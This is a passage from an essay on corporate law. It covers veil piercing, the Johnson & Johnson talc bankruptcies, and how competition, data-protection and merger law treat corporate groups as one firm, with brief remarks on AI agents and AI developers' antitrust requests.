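The asset view comes closest to what these rules forbid. Hacking law protects the owner's power to decide who may enter a computer, and trade secret law protects her power to decide who may learn a recipe. Neither requires the intruder to take anything away from her. But the asset view has to borrow from the open-systems view the idea that the owner must maintain the boundary herself. She loses trade secret protection if she doesn't guard the secret, and under *hiQ* she can't use the CFAA to keep people away from a web page she has left open.

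Contracts protect firms more than the asset view would suggest. hiQ lost under LinkedIn's user agreement, and Amazon turned to contract law when hacking law failed. Courts also hold outsiders liable for deliberately persuading someone to break a contract, a rule that goes back to *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), in which one London theater manager lured away another's opera singer. The café could be liable under this rule if its agent knowingly paid the drivers to break a promise about their rounds.

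Treating a company as a separate pool of assets mainly explains who can sue. If someone steals a baking company's ovens, the claim belongs to the company, not to the woman who owns its shares. The group-agent view gets the least support. It is illegal for a rival to bribe the company secretary to change what the board votes on, but bribery can be forbidden without a theory of the company's mind.

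A case that the Ninth Circuit left open could test the asset view against the contract view. Suppose the café's agent runs on its developer's servers and logs in to the bakery's ordering page with the café's valid password. The bakery has told the developer to keep its agents out, but the developer has never agreed to the bakery's terms, and the agent only places the café's usual order. Under the asset view, the developer has intruded because the bakery owns the right to exclude it, and *Power Ventures* favors that result. Under the contract view, only promises matter, so the developer hasn't intruded, though the café may have broken a promise to the bakery. Wu's test also favors the developer.

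Testing the open-systems view would require a case closer to *Hamidi*. An agent might send the bakery a thousand polite, truthful questions a day that each take the clerk two minutes to answer. The computers would still work, no secret would get out, and nobody would have broken a promise, but answering all the questions would take more than thirty hours a day. If a court let the bakery sue, it would be protecting the organization's ability to function, which the majority in *Hamidi* declined to do.

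## Whether owners can redraw the legal boundary to escape liability

In 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which owned two cabs. William Carlton held shares in Seon and in nine other companies that also owned two cabs each. Walkovszky said the ten companies shared financing, supplies, repairs, staff and garages, and so in practice were one fleet.

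Seon had little that Walkovszky could take. It apparently carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 of insurance on each cab and still owed money on the cabs. Its medallions, the city's permits to run a taxi, were valuable, but city law seems to have kept creditors from taking them. So Walkovszky also sued Carlton personally.

Walkovszky lost his claim against Carlton, at least at first. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals ruled by five votes to two that the complaint gave no reason to make Carlton pay. Judge Stanley Fuld distinguished two claims that are easily confused. One was that Seon was a fragment of a larger taxi business, in which case the larger business should pay and Walkovszky could pursue the other nine companies. The other was that Seon was a dummy for Carlton, who was really running taxis on his own account, in which case Carlton should pay. Walkovszky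 had described only the first situation. Winning on that claim would get him a claim on eighteen more cabs, which were probably mortgaged too.

In dissent, Judge Kenneth Keating argued that the owners had deliberately given these companies too little capital and drained their income, knowing that a fleet on the streets day and night was bound to hurt people. Fuld feared that a ruling against Carlton would also expose thousands of drivers who each ran a single cab through a company with the same minimum insurance. He thought that if the $10,000 minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Keating had a fairly good answer, which was to spare owners whose companies couldn't afford more insurance. But judges would then have to work out in each case how much insurance the business could have afforded.

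Walkovszky rewrote his complaint. A lower appeals court let the new version go ahead, though one judge objected that it still didn't show Carlton doing business as an individual (Counsel Stack, *Walkovszky v. Carlton*).

### When courts make owners pay

Walkovszky wanted the court to pierce the veil and make Carlton pay his company's debt. American states word the test differently, but courts in most of them ask whether the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and whether respecting the separation would help the owner commit a fraud or a similar injustice. Judges look for personal and company money in the same account, missing records, profits paid out while bills go unpaid, and too little capital for the risks of the business.

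Owning all of a company's shares isn't enough to make someone liable for its debts, as Salomon's creditors found out. A court may hold the bakery's owner liable if she pays her mortgage from the baking company's account and keeps no books, but it probably won't if she keeps separate accounts and has the company pay a fair rent for the building. She has the same control over the business in both cases, so her liability depends partly on how well she does the paperwork.

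In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up waste from a chemical plant that had belonged to its subsidiary, Ott Chemical. The Superfund statute imposes cleanup costs on whoever owned or operated a polluting site. Some lower courts had held parent companies liable for being generally involved in a subsidiary's business. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and left two routes to liability, which Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript*, describe as derivative, where the government pierces the corporate veil, and direct, where it shows that the parent itself operated the plant.

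To decide whether a parent is directly liable, a court has to look at the parent's relationship with the plant rather than with the subsidiary, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) told its clients. Approving Ott's budget would be ordinary oversight, but sending someone from head office to manage the plant's waste might not be. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the justices noted that an agent of CPC alone had played a "conspicuous part" in handling the toxic risks, and they thought this was enough to keep the question of CPC's own liability open. One awkward consequence is that a parent that leaves its subsidiary to cope with dangerous waste may be safer from lawsuits than one that sends an expert to help.

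England has narrowed the doctrine further. Michael Prest, an oil trader, owed his former wife Yasmin £17.5 million after their divorce and was determined not to pay. He controlled a group of companies, two of which owned seven houses or flats in Britain. He drew on the companies' cash as he pleased, and the trial judge accepted that the group was in effect his money box. An American court might well have thought this a good case for piercing, but the UK Supreme Court, in *Prest v. Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), started from the rule in *Salomon* that a company's property belongs to the company.

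Lord Sumption allowed an exception for evasion. In the passage quoted by New Law Journal, the exception covers a person who already has a legal obligation and deliberately evades it "by interposing a company under his control". Two older English cases fit this exception. In one, a man who had promised not to compete with his former employer set up a company and competed through it. In the other, a man who had agreed to sell a house changed his mind and transferred it to a company he owned, and the court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

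Prest hadn't done this, because his companies had acquired the properties long before the divorce. Yasmin Prest won instead because, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports, the court found that the companies held the seven properties on trust for her husband, so the properties counted as his. The court didn't pierce the veil, since it only decided who really owned the houses. The other judges didn't all adopt Sumption's scheme, and one pointed out that nobody had argued about it in court. Still, Solicitors Journal advised lawyers that attempts to pierce the veil will fail in almost all cases and that they should try everything else first.

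Sumption's test covers only existing obligations. If the bakery's owner puts each delivery van in its own company today and one van hits a cyclist next year, the test doesn't apply, because she had no obligation to the cyclist when she made the arrangement. The English Court of Appeal had already held in 1990, in the asbestos case *Adams v Cape Industries*, that a corporate group may arrange its structure so that liability for its future activities falls on one member rather than another. But a parent company can owe a duty of its own. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from a subsidiary's copper mine, partly because Vedanta had arguably taken on responsibility for how the mine was run. As in *Bestfoods*, the claim depended on the parent's own conduct.

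### Pooling a group in bankruptcy

Walkovszky's claim against the other nine taxi companies, if successful, would have made all ten liable as a single business without reaching Carlton's personal assets. A bankruptcy court can combine a whole corporate group in a similar way through substantive consolidation, which pools the companies' assets and debts and cancels what they owe one another.

In the earlier example of the bakery and the boats, consolidating the two companies would give the boatyard another £52,000. Of this, £20,000 would come from the owner and £32,000 from the mill, although the mill had done nothing wrong and had lent only to the bakery. Consolidation can therefore take money from other creditors, unlike veil piercing, which usually takes it from owners.

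American courts are wary of consolidating related companies in bankruptcy, which pools their assets and debts. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to consolidate Owens Corning, a building-materials maker facing asbestos claims, with its subsidiaries. Banks had lent to the parent relying on guarantees from those subsidiaries, and pooling would have made the guarantees worthless. The court said that, unless the creditors agree, companies can be consolidated only if they ignored their separation so badly before the bankruptcy that creditors dealt with them as one, or if their affairs are so tangled that sorting them out would hurt every creditor.

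The first condition protects people who checked whom they were lending to. It protects someone in Walkovszky's position less, because a pedestrian doesn't rely on anything about a taxi company before one of its cabs hits him.

### What counts of court cases can tell us

*Piercing the Corporate Veil*, Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions reported up to 1985, found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them. None of those cases involved piercing against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Courts pierced more often in contract cases (42 percent) than in tort cases such as accidents (31 percent). This was surprising because a lender can protect itself in advance by asking for a personal guarantee, which an accident victim can't do.

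Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) covered 2,908 cases and found that courts pierced the veil in about 49 percent of them. Oh counted fraud claims separately and found that they succeeded most often among civil claims, and that tort claims succeeded somewhat more often than contract claims. Thompson's puzzle may therefore have arisen partly from how he sorted the cases, since a lender who was lied to has a complaint about both fraud and contract.

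In *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts used machine learning to analyze the text of 9,380 opinions, aiming more to explain and predict outcomes than to measure an overall success rate. They argued that courts pierce for three reasons: to carry out the purpose of a statute, to stop owners from getting credit by misrepresentation, and to settle a bankrupt's affairs in an orderly way. Too little capital, which Keating had emphasized, was rarely if ever enough by itself. Thompson had found that courts pierced in 73 percent of the cases in which they mentioned inadequate capital, but judges may mention it mainly after deciding to pierce for some other reason. Similarly, labels such as "alter ego" usually express the result rather than explain it.

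None of these figures measures the chance that an ordinary owner will have to pay. Suppose 1,000 people have unpaid claims against small companies. Lawyers tell 940 that suing the owner is hopeless, and they give up. Another 20 have such strong evidence that the owner settles. The remaining 40 go to judgment, and 18 win. A researcher who reads the judgments will report a success rate of 45 percent, though owners paid on only 38 of the 1,000 claims. If courts became much more willing to hold owners liable, more people with weaker claims would sue, and the published rate might barely change.

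### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

Carlton's companies existed before the accident, but Johnson & Johnson, the American health-care company, tried to move its boundary after tens of thousands of people had sued. They claimed that its talc-based baby powder had caused ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer usually linked to asbestos. The company has always denied that its talc contained asbestos or caused cancer.

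Texas law lets a company divide into two and choose which one gets each asset and debt, a transaction called a divisional merger. In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson's consumer subsidiary used it to split into one company that kept the business and another, LTL Management, that took the talc claims. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later. Lawyers call this maneuver a "Texas two-step". *Johnson & Johnson Adds $1.1B to Proposed Talc Settlement* (Spector, Knauth and Roy, 2024) describes its aim as forcing all claimants into one settlement without the parent having to file for bankruptcy.

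Courts can undo a transfer that strips a debtor of the means to pay, so Johnson & Johnson promised to support LTL with up to about $61 billion. LTL's first bankruptcy failed because of that promise. In January 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, a federal appeals court found that a company with such backing wasn't in financial distress and didn't belong in bankruptcy.

LTL filed again within hours of the formal dismissal. Johnson & Johnson had replaced the old promise with a settlement offer of $8.9 billion, which its lawyers said was LTL's only financial resource. A judge dismissed the second case that July, again because LTL wasn't in enough financial distress. If Johnson & Johnson gave LTL plenty of money, LTL didn't need bankruptcy, but giving it too little would let the claimants say that Johnson & Johnson had cheated them.

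Johnson & Johnson made its third attempt through a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, in a Texas court. It announced in September 2024 that it would commit about $8 billion and that about 83 percent of current claimants supported the plan. In March 2025 the judge rejected the plan, after finding serious faults in how lawyers had collected the votes and in terms that would have shielded companies not in bankruptcy. Johnson & Johnson chose not to appeal and went back to fighting the claims one by one.

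Johnson & Johnson did rather well outside bankruptcy. In July 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered about 67,000 plaintiffs to explain why their claims should survive, citing "deep skepticism" about whether they could prove that talc had caused their particular cancers, according to Verus' *Litigation Update* (2026). Days later, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion agreement covering about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, or roughly $72,000 each before lawyers' fees. As of December 2026, the company is relying on this ordinary settlement instead of bankruptcy. The agreement depends on at least 95 percent of the claims being included, and the first payment, of no more than $3 billion, is due in 2027.

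#### Equal payment or an escape from juries

Defenders of the two-step can point to how unevenly juries treat similar people. One jury awarded billions to 22 women, while other plaintiffs got nothing. A bankruptcy court can pay people with similar illnesses similar amounts and set money aside for those who fall ill later. It can also bind a minority that refuses a deal most claimants want and might otherwise delay everyone's payment.

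Opponents reply that bankruptcy is a bargain in which a debtor puts its assets under a court's control and gets protection from lawsuits. Johnson & Johnson, which was far from insolvent, wanted the protection while keeping its own business out of court. Fortune (2024) calculated that an earlier offer of $6.475 billion, spread over decades, came to less than a fifth of one year's net earnings. The bankruptcies also stopped the lawsuits for much of three years, and some of the people waiting had cancer.

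The 2026 settlement helps the opponents' case, because it shows that a company can settle with tens of thousands of people at once without bankruptcy. Chris Seeger, a plaintiffs' lawyer who helped negotiate it, said in Insurance Journal's *Johnson & Johnson Announces $5.5 Billion Settlement of Talc Lawsuits* (2026) that claimants would be paid within 18 months, rather than over more than a decade, and that the total is not capped. But the settlement excludes future claims, which Seeger said is partly why current claimants get more. Someone diagnosed in 2030 will have to sue on her own, so the defenders of bankruptcy were right to worry about future claimants. It is hard to say which route would have paid more overall, since the plaintiffs settled just after a serious setback in court.

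The rulings also don't rule out the two-step for every company, since the objection to Johnson & Johnson's first two cases was that LTL wasn't in financial distress. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, used the two-step in 2017 to put its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall, and courts in another part of the country repeatedly declined to dismiss Bestwall's bankruptcy.

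### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in industries that exposed workers to long-term health hazards. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. This suggests that owners redraw company boundaries on a large scale to avoid liability, though hazardous industries may have had other reasons to favor small companies.

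Pat Akey and Ian Appel ran a cleaner test in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. The Supreme Court's ruling therefore gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where the courts already treated parents and subsidiaries as strictly separate. Akey and Appel compared how subsidiaries' toxic emissions changed in the two areas. If emissions had risen by 3 percent where the law changed and fallen by 4 percent elsewhere, for example, they would attribute the 7-percentage-point difference to the ruling.

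They found that the added protection raised subsidiaries' emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The plants were investing less in equipment and methods that reduce pollution, as one would expect if their parent companies were less worried about paying for the cleanup. Production didn't seem to have increased.

This is better evidence than the counts of court cases, because it includes plants that nobody ever sued. But plants report their own emissions, so a change in reporting could look like a change in pollution. Akey and Appel also studied only a modest strengthening of limited liability between parents and subsidiaries. Their result doesn't show what would happen if a country abolished limited liability for shareholders, or whether the harm from the extra pollution exceeded any savings. It does suggest that the legal boundary affects how much plants pollute, as well as who pays afterwards.

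### Making shareholders pay for accidents

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) sets out Hansmann and Kraakman's alternative for accident victims, a proportionate rule like California's. Under this rule, if a company with $10 million causes $50 million of harm, a shareholder with a thousandth of the shares would owe $40,000, regardless of her wealth or whether the other shareholders pay.

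Shareholders might sell as soon as they heard of trouble, so the proposal would place liability on whoever held the shares when victims first sued or when managers first realized that such lawsuits were very likely, whichever came first. Hansmann and Kraakman thought share prices would then reflect the risk of harming strangers, which would give managers a reason to reduce that risk.

Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that financial markets would get around the rule. Investors who were hard to sue, perhaps because they lived abroad or had few other assets, would buy the shares of dangerous companies, and other investors would get the same returns through other financial contracts. Janet Cooper Alexander raised a more practical problem that year. An American state court may have no power over a shareholder who lives elsewhere and whose only connection to the state is owning stock. Collecting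 $40,000 from each of a thousand people could also use up much of the money.

Hansmann and Kraakman replied that Congress could fix the jurisdictional problem and that avoiding the rule would be costly. California offers some support, since it had large companies with traded shares under its proportionate rule. Mark Weinstein later found no clear effect on the share prices of Californian companies when the state changed its law. But those shareholders mostly faced claims from ordinary creditors, not asbestos or talc cases with tens of thousands of victims.

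The proposal looks most workable for companies like Carlton's, with a few owners who live nearby and make the decisions. For these companies, though, a higher insurance minimum would achieve much of the same result with less litigation, as Fuld suggested. It would also help the victim of a driver whose only asset is one cab.

### The Dewberry companies

The Supreme Court recently declined, unanimously, to treat a corporate group as one business. John Dewberry, a property developer in the American South, owned a company called Dewberry Group and about 30 others, each of which owned a commercial building. The building companies had no staff. Dewberry Group did their legal, financial and marketing work, apparently for less than the market rate, and so lost money for decades while the building companies earned tens of millions of dollars. John Dewberry covered its losses with his own money.

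Dewberry Group also used a name that belonged to an unrelated company, Dewberry Engineers, and a trial judge found that it had done so in bad faith. Trademark law entitles the winner of such a case to the "defendant's profits". On paper Dewberry Group had none, but the judge looked at what he called economic reality, treated Dewberry Group and its affiliates as one company, and awarded Dewberry Engineers nearly $43 million.

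In *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a defendant is whoever the plaintiff sues, and Dewberry Engineers had sued only Dewberry Group. Under American law, companies with the same owner are separate unless a court pierces the veil, and Dewberry Engineers had never tried to show that the court should do so.

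Crouch (2025), in *Corporate Shells and Legal Loopholes*, warned that the decision might show companies how to limit their trademark liability. Mann (2025), in *Only named defendants' profits can be awarded in trademark suit, justices rule*, stressed that the decision is narrow. Mann's reading seems closer to the text. Kagan left open whether a lower court could still pierce the veil, look behind the accounts or use a clause of the trademark statute that permits a "just" sum. Dewberry Engineers could also have sued the building companies, although it would have had to show that they were liable.

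In a concurring opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained how a court could respect the legal separation between companies without accepting clever accounting. If Dewberry Group charged an affiliate $20,000 for marketing that would cost $100,000 on the open market, a court might treat the $80,000 difference as Dewberry Group's own earnings, which it had in effect given away in advance. If the owner later paid Dewberry Group $80,000 to keep it going, the court might see that as late payment for the same work, but it shouldn't count both amounts. Either way, the court is measuring what the defendant gained, which would usually be less than the affiliates' total profits because some of their rent comes from owning good buildings.

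### Which duties an owner can shed

The bakery's owner can limit much of her liability by setting up new companies, as long as she does so before the debts or accidents arise. If she moves the delivery business into its own company, limiting her liability to later lenders and suppliers is mostly fair, because they can check the company's accounts or ask her for a guarantee. She can limit her liability to future accident victims in the same way if she keeps the companies' money and records separate, but an injured cyclist's protection then depends largely on how much insurance the law requires.

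She has much less freedom once somebody has a claim. If she has promised to sell an oven, she can't escape that promise by transferring the oven to a company she controls. If a van has already hit the cyclist, courts can reverse a transfer meant to leave him with nothing. Johnson & Johnson's failures suggest the same, though American courts haven't settled how far a solvent company can divide itself after it has been sued.

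Forming a new company will not free her from duties that arise from her own actions. If she runs over the cyclist while driving the van, or tells the bakers to pour waste oil down the drain, she is liable even if a company owns the van and employs the bakers. Duties created by a statute depend on its wording. If Congress had written "the profits of the defendant and its affiliates", Dewberry Engineers would probably have kept far more of its award.

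Timing would matter just as much if the owner asked an AI agent to do the paperwork. It is lawful, though not very considerate, to register a company for each van before the first delivery, but courts tend to undo a transfer of the vans to a new company on the night after the accident. The companies register might look much the same in both cases, so the agent would need to know who already had a claim. Software that makes companies almost free to form and run would also remove one practical limit on splitting a business, the nuisance of keeping ten sets of books.

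It is less clear how much harm owners cause by splitting their businesses in advance. To find out, researchers would need records of every serious accident in an industry such as taxis or trucking, including those where victims dropped or settled their claims. The records would have to cover each victim's losses and compensation, the company's insurance, and the other companies its owners controlled. Insurers and company registers hold much of this information separately. Researchers could combine it and compare similar fleets, some held in one company and others split among many, before and after a state raised its insurance minimum. If split fleets had more accidents per mile or left more of their victims' losses unpaid, and the gap shrank when the minimum rose, that would be strong evidence that owners were splitting their businesses to shift costs onto strangers.

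## When competition law treats several companies as one

Competition law bans firms from agreeing to fix prices, so a court or regulator has to decide whether the companies involved are separate firms. If the bakery agrees with a rival that both will charge £3 for a loaf, they have formed a cartel, and in some countries the people who arranged it could go to prison. But the bakery's owner can run two shops through two companies and tell both to charge £3 without breaking the law, even though customers may be no better off. The law treats her companies as one firm, so her order isn't an agreement between separate firms.

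In competition law, American and European courts both treat some groups of companies as one firm, even though each company is registered separately. Lawyers call such a group a single economic entity. Unlike veil piercing, this treatment doesn't require anyone to have abused the separation between the companies.

### Copperweld and its subsidiary

In 1972 Copperweld Corporation bought Regal, a steel tubing maker, and put it into a wholly owned subsidiary. David Grohne, who had once run Regal, set up a competitor called Independence Tube and ordered a tubing mill from a supplier, Yoder. Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter. Yoder backed out two days later, and Independence opened nine months late.

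Independence sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired but that Yoder had not, so the only conspirators were a parent company and its subsidiary. The jury awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law.

In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held 5–3 that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a company doesn't conspire with one of its own divisions, because the two have no separate interests to combine. Copperweld's subsidiary, Regal, had been a division under its previous owner, and nothing suggested that it became more dangerous to competition when Copperweld incorporated it separately. Burger compared a parent and subsidiary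 to a team of horses with one driver, because the parent can take control at any moment even if it usually leaves the subsidiary alone.

A rule that counted each registered company separately would also be easy to evade. In 1951 the Court found that two subsidiaries of the liquor company Seagram had conspired, and Seagram responded by turning subsidiaries into divisions.

Burger admitted that his rule leaves a gap. One large firm can restrain trade as much as two smaller firms acting together, yet it breaks the law only if it threatens to monopolize the market. He thought Congress had good reason to accept the gap, since firms might compete less vigorously if judges could review all their internal decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, would have asked whether the conduct had harmed competition. He pointed out that the pressure on Independence's suppliers had much more to do with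 keeping a newcomer out than with running Copperweld and Regal efficiently.

Stevens was probably right about the letter, but Independence didn't need antitrust law to get compensation for it. The jury had also found that Copperweld wrongly interfered with the Yoder contract, and the judge had told the jurors to set the same damages for both wrongs. Treating Copperweld and Regal as one firm or two therefore mainly affected whether the damages would be tripled, a difference of about $5 million.

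### Thirty-two football teams and one licensing company

Twenty-six years later Stevens wrote the opinion for a unanimous Court in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). The league's 32 teams have separate owners, but in 1963 they formed a company to license their names and logos. The company let several manufacturers, including American Needle, make team caps. In December 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licenses, and the company gave Reebok the sole right for ten years to make caps for all 32 teams. American Needle sued, and the teams replied that they were a single firm for licensing purposes. Two lower courts agreed with the teams.

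The Supreme Court did not treat the teams as one firm. It asked whether the arrangement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking" that would otherwise have competed. The New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts each owned their own logo, so without the arrangement a cap maker could have struck a deal with either team. The teams do have to cooperate to play a game, but Stevens observed that a nut and a bolt also work only together, and the law still covers agreements between their makers. If a joint sales company were enough to turn competitors into one firm, any cartel could escape that law by registering one.

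After the ruling, a court still had to weigh the Reebok license's effects on competition to decide whether it was legal. Stevens expected many of the teams' joint decisions to pass that test.

Burger had written that a parent and its subsidiary have one "corporate consciousness", which sounds like the view that a firm is an agent. In *American Needle*, the Court avoided that question, saying it didn't matter whether the teams seemed like one firm in any metaphysical sense. *Antitrust Formalism Is Dead! Long Live Antitrust Formalism!* accuses the opinion of "perverse formalism" about the theory of the firm. The article describes the *Copperweld* rule as a way to spare courts the cost of weak lawsuits, and argues that the rule had become less necessary for this purpose because judges could by then dismiss implausible complaints early. If so, what courts count as one firm depends partly on the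 cost of litigation.

Partly owned companies are harder to classify, and *Copperweld* did not decide how to treat them. Suppose the bakery's owner sells 30 percent of the baking company to her pastry cook. She still controls it, but he now has separate interests. Reed Smith warned in 2010 that *American Needle*'s references to diverse interests, if taken literally, could mean that such a company can conspire with its majority owner.

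In 2026 some AI developers asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A company needs no exemption to tell its own subsidiary to stop training a model, but competitors that agree to stop are separate centers of decision. After *American Needle*, antitrust law would still apply to their agreement even if they formed a joint company to set the limits. A court might find that the agreement's benefits outweighed its harm, but the companies would risk a ruling against them. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at once.

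### The European undertaking

European competition law applies to "undertakings", economic units that may consist of several companies or people. Treating a corporate group as one undertaking can protect it from one charge and expose it to another.

The rule that treats several companies as one protected Parker Pen in *Viho v Commission* (1996). Parker had told its subsidiaries to sell only in their own countries, and Viho, a Dutch wholesaler, complained. Independent distributors who agreed to divide Europe this way would almost certainly have broken the law. But Parker's subsidiaries had no real freedom to choose their own policy, so the Court of Justice found no agreement between separate undertakings.

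The rule later worked against the chemicals group Akzo Nobel. Some of its subsidiaries had joined a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The European Commission fined the parent too, and the Court upheld the decision in 2009. When a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the law presumes that it has decisive influence over the subsidiary unless it can prove otherwise. Cauffman (2022), in *Case C-882/19 Sumal SL v. Mercedes Benz Trucks España SL*, summarizes the underlying test as whether the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all material respects instead of deciding for itself. Clifford Chance (2021) explains that the presumption also covers parents that own almost all the capital, and that a case involving Goldman Sachs extended it to voting rights.

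After *Akzo*, it was still unclear whether a subsidiary could be liable for its parent's part in a cartel. Sumal, a Spanish company, bought two trucks from Daimler's Spanish subsidiary between 1997 and 1999. In 2016 the European Commission found that Daimler had colluded on prices with fourteen other truck makers. Sumal sued the subsidiary for €22,204.35, but a Barcelona court rejected the claim because the Commission's decision didn't name the subsidiary.

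The Court of Justice disagreed with that reasoning, as its press release *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) explains. A victim can sue the subsidiary after proving that it has close economic, organizational and legal links with its parent and that its business has a specific connection to the cartel. Sumal could normally prove the second point by showing that the subsidiary sold the kind of trucks whose prices Daimler had fixed. The subsidiary may argue that it belongs to a different unit, but it can't dispute a cartel that the Commission has already found. *Court of Justice Sumal judgment* notes that victims can now sue in their home country much more easily. That could determine whether a €22,000 claim is worth bringing.

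*Akzo* overrides limited liability, since an owner has to pay for its company's wrongdoing. *Sumal* does nearly the reverse by weakening entity shielding. Suppose a holding company owns the baking company and secretly fixes bread prices with a rival. The cafés can claim against the baking company, and if it can't pay everyone, the flour mill may have to share the baking company's assets with them. The mill could hardly have allowed for a secret cartel when it sold flour on credit. But the cafés have a decent claim to that money, because the baking company collected the inflated prices.

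American law treats a parent and its subsidiary as one firm when they are accused of conspiring together (*Copperweld*), but normally as separate firms when someone wants one to pay for the other (*Bestfoods* and *Dewberry*). Corporate groups therefore get the protection of being one firm with less of the liability. The European rule looks fairer, since a group that benefits from being treated as one firm must also accept the liability. But the American position isn't contradictory, because whether two companies could have competed and whether one should pay the other's debts are different questions, and a legislature could reasonably answer them differently.

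### Whose turnover sets the fine

The European Union also uses the concept of an undertaking outside competition law. ILVA, a Danish furniture chain, had kept the personal data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, about €201,000, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned ILVA. The trial court imposed only 100,000 kroner, reasoning that ILVA was the only defendant, that it ran its own retail business, and that the group hadn't created it just to handle data.

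When the case reached the Court of Justice, the judges explained in *Affaire C-383/23* (2025) that the undertaking matters only for deciding how much to fine, not whom to fine. The data-protection regulation caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4 percent of the undertaking's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. ILVA's turnover in 2016/17 was about €241 million, and 4 percent of that is under €10 million, so the cap would be €20 million if ILVA stood alone. The whole group's turnover of about €881 million raises the cap to roughly €35 million.

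Both caps are far above what the prosecutors wanted, so the ruling probably mattered more for its other requirement, that courts consider the undertaking when judging whether a fine is proportionate and large enough to deter. Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025) reports that the Danish High Court then imposed the full 1.5 million kroner. The size of the fine reflected the wealth of the whole group, though only ILVA had broken the rules. If courts looked only at the subsidiary's wealth, a group could put its riskiest data in a small subsidiary and treat the fines as a minor expense.

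The EU AI Act is less clear about whose turnover counts. For banned uses of AI, it allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of an undertaking's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It doesn't define "undertaking", and unlike the data-protection regulation, it doesn't refer to competition law for the meaning. Courts will probably follow *ILVA* anyway. The Act's separate rule for developers of general-purpose models doesn't use the word, and caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of "their" turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €200 million in sales that belongs to a group with €300 billion, the maximum is €15 million if only the developer's own sales count, but €9 billion if the group's do.

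### Taking over a firm without buying the company

Merger law also requires identifying firms, because it applies when one firm takes over another. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, including two of its founders. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It didn't buy the company, which carried on with new staff.

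Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) nevertheless found that it could review the deal as a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it explained that the law concerns "enterprises", which are sets of business activities, not legal entities. The CMA therefore looked at whether the activities could continue under the new owner. AI models quickly become obsolete unless somebody keeps developing them, so it considered the development team the core of the business. With the team and the license, Microsoft could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA said that hiring a team with the relevant knowledge might be enough even without a license. British guidance already allowed for this, but according to Weil, an American law firm, the CMA hadn't previously considered a hiring deal of this kind.

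The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had very few British users and competitors could easily copy its features. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but couldn't review it because a court ruling had led member states to withdraw their requests for an investigation.

This reasoning fits badly with the view that a firm consists of the assets it owns, because Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others, and nobody can own a team of engineers. The reasoning fits Rajan and Zingales's theory better, since Inflection's staff took much of the business with them, as Maurice Saatchi's colleagues had.

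Other companies have since made similar deals. In July 2025 Google licensed technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding software, and hired its chief executive and several researchers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, its brand and most of its staff. That December the chipmaker Nvidia licensed the technology of a competitor, Groq, and hired its founder, while Groq continued as a separate company. On the CMA's reasoning, an authority couldn't tell from the companies register whether Google's or Nvidia's deal was a merger. It would have to find out which activities moved with the people.

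When the CMA measured the two sides' shares of the chatbot market, it counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Yet in March 2025, in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, the CMA decided that the partnership didn't qualify for a merger investigation. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that British law recognizes three levels of control: material influence, actual control and legal control. The two decisions are consistent because the CMA found that Microsoft hadn't moved from the first level to the second, so the partnership didn't count as a new takeover.

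### Five answers for one group

Suppose the bakery's owner puts the baking company and her boat-hire company under a holding company that owns all the shares in both. European law would probably draw the following boundaries.

| Legal question | Companies included |
|---|---|
| Which companies are too closely connected to form a cartel with one another? | all three |
| Whom can a café sue if the holding company fixed the price of bread? | the holding company and the baking company |
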